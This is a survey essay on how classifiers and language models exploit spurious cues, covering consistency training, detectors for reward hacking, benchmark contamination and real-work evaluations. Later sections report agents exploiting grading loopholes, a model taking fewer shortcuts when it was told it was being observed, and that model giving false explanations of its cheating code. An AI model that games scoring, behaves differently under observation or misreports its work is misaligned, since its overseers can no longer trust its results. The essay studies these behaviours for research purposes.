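| Brightness of a square; brightness of the background | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling; watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair; gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour tint | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |

CFKD had the best average accuracy across groups on six of the nine datasets, but it had an advantage over the other methods because its teacher was a model trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert who knows the right answers. Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because it reused 32 of the original training images instead of using new ones. In a version of the cancer task with a weaker correlation, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Only P-ClArC, which suppresses the direction in a network's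 activations that represents the cue, raised both average and worst-group accuracy on all nine datasets, though worst-group accuracy rose by just 0.6 points on one of them.

If a group has only two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which makes it hard to choose settings or decide when to stop training. Delzer and Bender also tried labeling the cues with an automatic tool, but it produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets.

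More recent results are also uneven. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% with ordinary training, while the averages for the correction methods ranged from 63% to 95%. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that the problem is harder when there are several cues, because each group has fewer examples. If only some of the cues are labelled, correcting for those can make the model rely more on the others, which is known as the Whac-a-Mole effect.

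### Comparing post-training algorithms

Developers of language models might also hope to avoid shortcuts by choosing a different training algorithm. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce good answers, with two methods that also use bad answers. DPO learns from pairs of good and bad answers, while KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) learns from single answers marked as good or bad.

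They planted patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training data. In one dataset, for example, only the good answers contained an irrelevant date. They trained 162 models, one for each combination of three Llama models, nine datasets, three algorithms and the two percentages.

No algorithm was the most robust on every task. DPO and KTO did better in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better on most document tasks, often scoring 40% to 48% compared with 30% to 34% for the other two. Accuracy often fell when more of the data contained the pattern, but in some mathematics experiments it stayed the same or rose slightly.

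These results are weak evidence about shortcuts. DPO and KTO already led in mathematics at 10%, and without models trained on clean data, their lead could reflect a general difference between the algorithms. Three of the nine datasets restricted the range of answers instead of adding a cue. The researchers also measured accuracy but didn't run a crossed test, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show that a model was following the planted pattern.

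### Consistency training

A cue such as a user's suggested answer is sometimes right, so a good correction would be *selective*, meaning that the model would resist wrong suggestions but still use correct ones.

Consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way with and without a cue, doesn't require the right answers. The model's own response without the cue serves as the target. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four versions:

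- Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to give the answer it gave without the cue.
- Activation consistency training (ACT) makes the model's activations similar with and without the cue.
- Attention consistency training (AttCT) does the same for attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones.
- Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) uses reinforcement learning to make the model give the cued answer about as often with the cue as without it.

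The researchers trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggestion such as "I believe the answer is B", which was correct for 239 of the questions. They then tested the models on new questions with the trained cue and with five cue types not used in training, including a planted earlier answer, an irrelevant fact about one option and wrongly labelled examples. They wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 were right.

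The table shows how often a wrong cue made a model switch to the cued answer, as a percentage of the questions it answered correctly without a cue.

| Training | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, held-out types | Llama, trained cue | Llama, held-out types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 42.1% |
| BCT | 11.6% | 42.1% | 35.0% | 42.1% |
| ACT | 24.1% | 47.9% | 23.6% | 32.6% |
| AttCT | 25.7% | 48.6% | 27.4% | 34.8% |
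| RMCT | 9.1% | 28.2% | 4.2% | 18.8% |

All four methods weakened the effect of the trained cue, and most had a smaller effect on the held-out cue types. RMCT's results for Gemma look better than they are because the model had become biased toward answering D, which it did on 54% of questions without a cue. A model that usually answers D will seldom follow a cue that suggests B.

Some of BCT's effect on Gemma had nothing to do with consistency. Training Gemma on the same answers without the cue still lowered its rate for the trained cue from 49.0% to 23.7%, about two-thirds of BCT's reduction. The same training raised Llama's rate.

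#### Correct cues lost as much influence

To test whether the correction was selective, Gupta and colleagues used questions that the models answered wrongly without a cue, both before and after training. They added a suggestion of either the correct answer or another wrong one. The table shows how often the models gave the suggested answer before and after training.

| Model and training | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
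|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% |
| Gemma, ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% |
| Llama, BCT | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Llama, ACT | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Llama, AttCT | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Llama, RMCT | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Correct and wrong suggestions lost about the same amount of influence, with differences between −2 and +7 percentage points. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they had predicted that every method would reduce the use of correct cues, and every method did so in every training run.

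This happens because BCT trains the model to give the same answer it gives without a cue, even when that answer is wrong and the user suggests the right one. Of the 239 correct suggestions in the training data, 144 conflicted with the answer Gemma was trained to give, and 114 with the answer Llama was trained to give.

RMCT's reward for a single answer is −(p − p₀)(y − p), where p is how often the model gives the cued answer when the cue is present, p₀ is how often it does so when the cue is absent, and y is 1 if this answer is the cued one and 0 if it isn't. With p = 0.7 and p₀ = 0.2, the cued answer gets a reward of −0.15 and any other answer gets +0.35. The formula doesn't include whether the cue is right. All four objectives reach their best value when the cue has no effect.

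#### Targets that took correctness into account

Gupta and colleagues also tried two changes to BCT's targets. One combined the model's own probabilities for each answer with an assumption that the cue is right 80% of the time. If the model gives options A, B, C and D probabilities of 50%, 40%, 5% and 5%, a suggestion of B raises B's probability to 89%, while a suggestion of C raises C's only to 39%. The model should therefore learn to accept a suggestion more readily when it already gives that answer a higher probability.

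The other change used the correct answers to set the training targets. It kept the model's own target when that was right, replaced it with the correct answer when only the cue was right, and left out questions where both were wrong.

Neither change made the correction selective. The researchers counted a correction as selective if it lowered the use of wrong cues by at least 5 percentage points and the use of correct cues by no more than half as much. On Gemma, averaged over several cue positions, ordinary BCT lowered the use of wrong cues by 30 points and of correct cues by 38. The drops were 19 and 28 points with the 80% assumption, and 23 and 24 with the correct answers. On Llama, neither version clearly reduced the use of wrong cues.

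One possible reason is that a suggestion reads the same whether it is right or wrong. The model can tell the difference only from what it knows about the question, and these were small models trained on about a thousand questions. Other training objectives may work better. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026), cited by Gupta and colleagues, used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, with cues that were right half the time. Those models kept their performance when the cue was right.

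#### The effect faded after the answer options

In training, the cue always came before the question. The researchers then ran tests with the cue in four positions. The table shows the share of harmful cue-following that each method removed in Llama. A negative number means the model followed wrong cues more often than before.

| Training | Before the question | Before the options | After the options | End of the prompt |
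|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 72.0% | 45.5% | −15.2% | −20.7% |
| ACT | 92.5% | 69.8% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| AttCT | 92.0% | 66.5% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| RMCT | 97.3% | 92.3% | 74.7% | 61.5% |

Gemma showed a similar drop, including with RMCT once the researchers accounted for the model's preference for D. Cues near the end had more influence to begin with, but the drop remained when the researchers compared cues of similar strength.

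Language models process text in order, which may explain part of this. A cue at the end of a prompt can't affect the activations for the question before it. ACT and AttCT mostly trained the model to process the question the same way whether or not a cue came before it, which helps little when the cue comes after.

Putting the training cues in all four positions made BCT more effective against cues at the end of the prompt, where it removed 93% of harmful cue-following in Gemma, up from 18%, and 55% in Llama. But in Llama its effect on cues before the question fell by about half, and correct cues still lost more influence than wrong ones.

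#### The same attention heads carried the remaining errors

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, had already traced how cues affect a model's answer. "Reader" attention heads attend to the letter of the cued option, and "writer" heads pass much of the cue's effect on to the answer. In three models, they took questions on which a cue had changed the answer from right to wrong, and set the activity of eight heads back to what it was without the cue. This restored 69% to 92% of the right answers across four cue types, while doing the same to random sets of heads restored at most 8%.

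Pretrained models already have these heads. After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, a pretrained Llama model followed cues in chat format about as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. The final stage of reinforcement learning strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. The same circuit played only a modest role when models wrote free-form answers.

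In the consistency-training experiments, patching this circuit corrected 60% to 91% of the cue-induced errors that remained after training, while patching random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Before training, patching the circuit corrected 82% of cue-induced errors in Gemma and 65% in Llama. Most of the errors that remained after training came from held-out cue types, which the training had affected less. But patching also corrected 72% to 97% of the remaining errors caused by the trained cue, although some of these percentages are based on few errors.

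Consistency training had therefore weakened the cue's effect without removing the mechanism behind it. When the researchers copied attention weights from the trained models into the originals, the layers before the circuit accounted for most of the effect of ACT and AttCT. Removing the circuit wouldn't necessarily be better, because if its heads also carry correct suggestions, switching them off would be no more selective than the training was.

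### How to evaluate a correction

A model that ignores every cue will get a perfect score on an evaluation that uses only wrong cues. Gupta and colleagues' position test avoids this by pairing each of 400 questions with both a correct and a wrong suggested answer, in six wordings and four positions, for a total of 19,200 prompts with cues. The correct and wrong suggestions should be tested on the same questions, because a model may rely more on suggestions on questions that are hard for it.

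Researchers need to report results for each new cue type separately, because an average can hide opposite changes. BCT left Llama's average for held-out types at 42.1%, but it lowered cue-following for planted earlier answers from 75% to 58% and raised it for misleading arguments from 51% to 74%. Researchers also need to say what "held-out" means. An earlier evaluation of AttCT reported almost no cue-following on held-out data, but those data combined new questions with the cue wordings used in training.

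The test should score the answers that a model writes. Researchers often use the most probable letter for the model's first token instead. For Llama trained with BCT, that letter differed from the written answer on 19.7% of prompts, and using it produced a false increase in cue-following.

Accuracy on questions without cues shows whether a correction has damaged the skill or improved it. BCT lowered Gemma's accuracy on MMLU from 59.6% to 51.2%. On the researchers' own test questions, the four methods changed cue-free accuracy by −5 to +4 percentage points, so even large reductions in cue-following brought little or no improvement at the task.

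## Shortcuts and skill in current reasoning models and agents

Most of the models in earlier sections answered a question straight away. Current models usually write out their reasoning first, and many work as *agents*, which take a series of actions such as running code and reading the output. This allows other kinds of shortcut, because the prompt may contain a hint about the answer or the program that scores the work may have a loophole. For example, an agent that has to speed up a program could move the slow part to a place where the timer doesn't measure it. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

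### Learned associations and deliberate shortcuts

Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected some correct sums because of how the user worded the question, and removing the word "hard" from one question made GPT-5.2 get it wrong. A learned association between wording and response could be enough to produce these errors. Nothing suggests that either model noticed the wording and decided to rely on it.

An agent that moves work outside the timed part of a program has to find out how the scoring works, at least the first time, and see that the score can improve without the program getting faster. Here, a model uses a shortcut *knowingly* if it represents the difference between the intended solution and the shortcut, and that representation affects what it does, whether or not the model is conscious.

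Tests should distinguish a learned association from a search for loopholes. A learned association should weaken as the cue gets less like the ones in training, and it shouldn't help with an unfamiliar loophole. A model that searches for loopholes could find a new kind, and might not exploit it if it predicts that someone will check. Randomising a cue in the training data can therefore remove an association, but closing one loophole doesn't stop a model from searching for others. The two behaviours can overlap, because a model that first finds a loophole by reasoning may exploit it automatically after many rewards.

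### Answers that pass only with a hint or loophole

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, call an answer *shortcut reasoning* if it passes the scoring while a hint or loophole is present but fails without it. The model also writes out plausible steps, so a reader may not notice anything wrong.

The researchers created such answers in three ways. In the first, they added a statement to the prompt that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a particular value, which was always correct. In the second, they used reinforcement learning on questions that contained the answer, unlabeled. Each mathematics question was numbered with its own answer, and each programming prompt began with the correct solution. In the third, the questions were normal, but the scoring during training wrongly accepted any multiple of 5 in mathematics and any answer containing a "2"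 in programming.

For the two kinds of hint, the researchers removed the hint and had the model answer again. For the faulty scoring, they kept the same answer and scored it correctly. For example, if the right answer is 12 and the model gives 15, the answer passes the faulty scoring but fails the correct scoring, so it counts as a shortcut.

This definition doesn't depend on whether the model acted knowingly, and the second and third settings may well have produced plain associations. The definition can also mislabel individual answers. Suppose a model solves a question half the time whatever the prompt contains. If it gets one attempt with the hint and one without, 25% of the time it will be right with the hint and wrong without it, even though the hint had no effect. The opposite error occurs when a model copies a hint on a question it could have solved anyway, because it still answers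 correctly when the hint is removed.

#### Measuring when a model settles on its answer

Zhang and colleagues expected a model that takes a shortcut to settle on its answer early and then write reasoning that leads there. To measure this, they did the following:

1. Split the model's written reasoning into steps.
2. After each step, discard the rest and insert the markers that end the reasoning and open the answer.
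3. Record the probabilities the model gives to every possible next token, and calculate their entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.
4. Treat low entropy as high confidence, plot the confidence over the course of the reasoning, and measure the area under the curve.

Entropy is high when the model spreads probability across several tokens. With natural logarithms, it is 1.39 if four tokens are equally likely and 0.17 if one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each. Suppose a model works out a problem, and its entropy at four points is 1.4, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1, an average of about 0.8. A model that took the answer from a hint might have an entropy of 0.2 at all four points. Lower entropy means higher confidence, so the second model has the larger area under its confidence curve, and the detector would flag it.

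The method doesn't require the right answer. An alternative that tracked the probability of the right answer reached an AUROC of 0.947 for the hidden hints in mathematics, but only 0.100 for the faulty scoring. The alternative ranked most of the faulty-scoring pairs the wrong way round because that loophole led the model towards wrong answers.

#### How well early commitment identifies shortcuts

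The researchers tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They compared their detector with GPT-4o, which read the written reasoning, and with TRACE, which samples eight answers from shortened versions of the reasoning to see how soon they pass. The table gives the results for Llama 3.2 3B. The F1 score combines the share of flagged answers that are shortcuts with the share of shortcuts that the detector flags, and a perfect score is 1.

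| Task and shortcut | GPT-4o, F1 | TRACE, F1 | Early commitment, F1 | Early commitment, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, professor's hint | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Mathematics, hidden hint | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Mathematics, faulty scoring | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Programming, professor's hint | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Programming, hidden hint | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
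| Programming, faulty scoring | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Early commitment did about as well as TRACE in mathematics and took roughly a fifteenth of the time. Its results in programming were modest. For comparison, a detector that flagged every answer would get an F1 of 0.67 if half the answers were shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker results in programming to the length of the answers, because the method looks only at the first token of each one.

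The labels make the mathematics results more convincing in one respect. An answer to a hinted question was labeled a shortcut only if the model failed the question without the hint, so these questions were harder for it on average. A model normally takes longer to settle on an answer to a hard question, which should have made the shortcuts harder for the detector to identify.

When Zhang and colleagues asked the models whether an answer would pass, the models were often less confident about shortcut answers than about the others. This may be because the models had copied answers to questions they couldn't solve, which gave them good reason to doubt those answers. The researchers instead interpret the lower confidence as sandbagging.

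A model can commit to an answer early without using a shortcut if the question is easy. When it adds 7 and 5, for example, it computes the answer before writing any reasoning, as the arithmetic circuits in the section on internal evidence showed. The researchers used only mathematics questions that were challenging for an older model, and a more ordinary mixture of questions would probably cause more false alarms. They also chose the detector's threshold with labelled examples, which someone looking for an unknown shortcut wouldn't have. Holding out one of the three kinds of shortcut when choosing the threshold would show how much the detector depends on those examples.

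Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models detect shortcuts. They gave two leading reward models an equal mixture of right and wrong answers, with and without shortcuts. In mathematics, the share of accepted answers that were right was 9.4 percentage points higher than the share that were free of shortcuts. In programming, the gap was about 7 points. Training a model with these scores could reward it for taking shortcuts.

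When the detector flagged an answer, the researchers added a sentence warning that it probably didn't reflect how the model had decided. The reward models then accepted fewer shortcuts. A plain warning worked better than one that gave a percentage. The reward models were responding to the warning and hadn't learned to recognise shortcuts themselves, so any mistake by the detector would affect their scores too.

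### Taking fewer shortcuts under observation

A model that knowingly takes shortcuts may take fewer when it believes someone is measuring its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports this in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The author works with Goodhart Labs, which is building a benchmark from *honeypots*, tasks with a planted loophole to see whether an agent will use it.

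In one honeypot, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same sentence, the older Fable 5.1 went from 57% to 53%. The sentence didn't close the loophole or make the task easier, so the difference between the two models has to come from how they responded to it.

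Fable 5.2 may have understood that cheating would count against it, or it may have learned that prompts mentioning benchmarks of behaviour call for careful conduct. In the second case, the sentence is a trigger like those in earlier sections. Someone could test this by describing the observation in unfamiliar words, by adding an equally long sentence about something else, or by telling the model that nobody will look at the result. If Fable 5.2 responds to the meaning, only the unfamiliar wording should lower the rate.

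The evidence is thin. The comparison covers one honeypot, which the author, peralice, chose because Fable 5.2 cheated on it. Because repeated runs are expensive, it also tests only one added sentence, which peralice picked as the most telling from an earlier experiment. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The post's original title called the model paranoid, but peralice changed it after a reader's comment.

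Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated on most of the tasks, and its average cheating rate across the whole benchmark was about 10%. Claude Opus 5.5 had the next lowest rate, about 30%. At first, peralice thought the automatic graders had flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions by mistake, because the model's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the explanations were false. They gave slightly different numbers from the ones in the code, and the difference changed what the code did.

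peralice also tried an ordinary programming task with weaknesses that nobody had planted. Fable 5.2 did an unusual amount of work outside the function that the test measured, and it tuned its solution to the test data. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does. Planted and accidental loopholes act as different types of cue here, and the model's low rate of exploiting planted loopholes did not reliably predict how it would treat accidental ones.

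### The case against benchmarks

If models can exploit both hints and scoring, a high score may be weak evidence of skill. Before these findings, Fodor (2025) argued in *Line Goes Up?* that benchmark scores are not a reliable measure of what language models can do in general.

Part of the argument concerns *contamination*, which occurs when test questions get into a model's training data. On the science benchmark SciEval, GPT-4 answered 65% of the published physics questions correctly but only 26% of newly generated ones. New questions may not solve the problem, because a model can learn a benchmark's form and structure as well as its answers. Developers also design and tune their models to score well on benchmarks. Fodor compares this to coaching for an IQ test, which raises people's scores but makes the test a worse predictor of how they will do on other tasks.

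Fodor then looks at benchmarks meant to be harder to game. In GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, experts did four times as well as non-experts on the hardest questions but only twice as well on the easier ones. Language models scored about the same on the hardest questions as on the easier ones. Fodor concludes that the models were probably answering differently from people, and may have used superficial rules of thumb. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second needs more evidence, since a model with real knowledge but different strengths from people could also find different questions hard.

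FrontierMath contains unpublished mathematics problems written by specialists. Its answers are numbers, so the scoring doesn't check the reasoning, and Fodor thought a model might do well by guessing with complicated rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest part of the benchmark. This makes guessing much less plausible than it was in 2025, but the score alone doesn't answer Fodor's objection, because it still doesn't measure the reasoning.

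RE-Bench gave machine-learning assignments to people and models, and both could see their test scores as they worked. People had too little time to make much use of the scores, while models could quickly try many small variations and keep the one that scored best. A model's high score may therefore partly reflect this trial and error rather than skill.

Fodor's other main argument is that models fail when someone changes a question slightly. In the studies the paper cites, ChatGPT changed between 20% and 40% of its answers after small changes in wording, and GPT-4 got nearly everything right on some versions of a test about other people's beliefs and nothing right on others. Newer models have long since replaced both, but the weakness persisted in Haiku 4.5's sums and Jiang and Zhai's reworded logic questions. More reasoning greatly reduced it on the logic questions.

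### Open problems

Testing a model on an unsolved problem avoids several of Fodor's objections. No training data can contain the solution, no answer key exists for the model to find, and the question doesn't come from a template whose wording tends to predict the answer.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Three points can form a triangle with all three pairs one unit apart, but with four points, at most five of the six pairs can be. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. The model proved that the number can grow faster than he conjectured, and nine outside mathematicians verified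 the proof.

This result also somewhat resembles a crossed test. A conjecture states what its author expected to be true, and later papers repeat it, so the written record was a cue for the answer "true". But the conjecture was false, so a model that followed the record would have tried to prove it and could not have produced a complete proof.

*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has since solved two open problems in theoretical physics, which had no known solutions for the model to recall. One is in the modular bootstrap, a method for working out which quantum theories are possible from the conditions they must satisfy. The other concerns the Hawking–Page transition, a change of state that involves black holes.

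Complete solutions also answer the part of Fodor's argument that FrontierMath left open, because a model can guess a number but has to get every step of a proof right. It is no longer defensible to say that models do well in advanced mathematics only because they have seen the answers or found patterns in how benchmarks are built.

Models can still draw on methods they have read about. This isn't a shortcut in the sense used here, because mathematicians do the same, and a known method leads to a new result only if it applies to the problem. But a skill can be narrow. As Fodor points out, chess programs play well without general intelligence.

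Solving one problem is little evidence of the range of problems a model can solve. Companies announce the problems their models solve but rarely the ones they fail to solve, so nobody can calculate a success rate from the announcements. A fixed list of problems would help, because the unsolved ones would count too. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, has built FrontierMath: Open Problems, a list of unsolved research problems that its staff discuss in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*

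### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch also tests models on jobs that its staff do regularly. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 such tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather background information and use tools, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest averages, at 65% each.

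Six newer models took the test in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score almost the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

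A model can meet a high share of requirements on average and still fail every task. Suppose a piece of work must meet all ten of its requirements. A model that meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, will deliver acceptable work only 14% of the time. An editor who receives an article with two serious errors may have to redo much of it.

The test shows that models with similar benchmark scores can differ in how well they do a job, and that a model can lead the benchmarks and still be unable to do one. This supports Fodor's complaint that few benchmark designers check whether their scores predict anything outside the benchmark. But the models could fail because they rely on cues, because they lack background knowledge that employees have, or because they stop too early, and an Epoch-style test can't separate these explanations. The test also covers only a few tasks from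 one organisation, whose work is unusual.

### Why strength and weakness can coexist

A model can disprove an old conjecture and still write an inadequate research article because mathematics has a dependable way to reject wrong answers, and most office work doesn't. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 0.1% chance of success. With 5,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. A proof checker or an expert can discard the failures, so a very low success rate is enough. Generating 5,000 drafts of an article helps only if somebody can pick out the best, and the models in Epoch's test preferred their own work even when a person's was better.

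Checking also matters in reinforcement learning, because a program can score a number or a piece of code far more easily than an article. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) makes this argument about writing, where people struggle to say what is good, so developers struggle to measure progress. In its February tests, agents struggled to copy an article from one website to another. Those results are too old to describe current models, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

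The need for easy checking also affects which abilities people see. Developers want benchmarks they can run automatically and often, so they choose tasks with clear instructions and a definite end. Even when benchmarks are built from professional work, their creators do much of the preparation for the model. In APEX-Agents, which Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* examines, each task comes with a prompt, a list of grading criteria, and the necessary files mixed with many irrelevant ones. The irrelevant files make the search more realistic, but someone has already chosen the question, which can be the hardest part of a research job.

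This evidence does not show that the two abilities are completely separate. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a model that often works at an expert's level but falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. Mollick adds that these gaps are no longer simple mistakes, which makes them harder to describe. This is one user's judgement after early access to the model, but it agrees with Epoch's finding that models did part of each job well.

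The Remote Labor Index lies between the two kinds of test. It uses real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations. Each project has a definite brief, but people judge whether the result is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index began in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for the newer model. Models have therefore improved quickly at work that no program can grade, at least when a client has specified the work.
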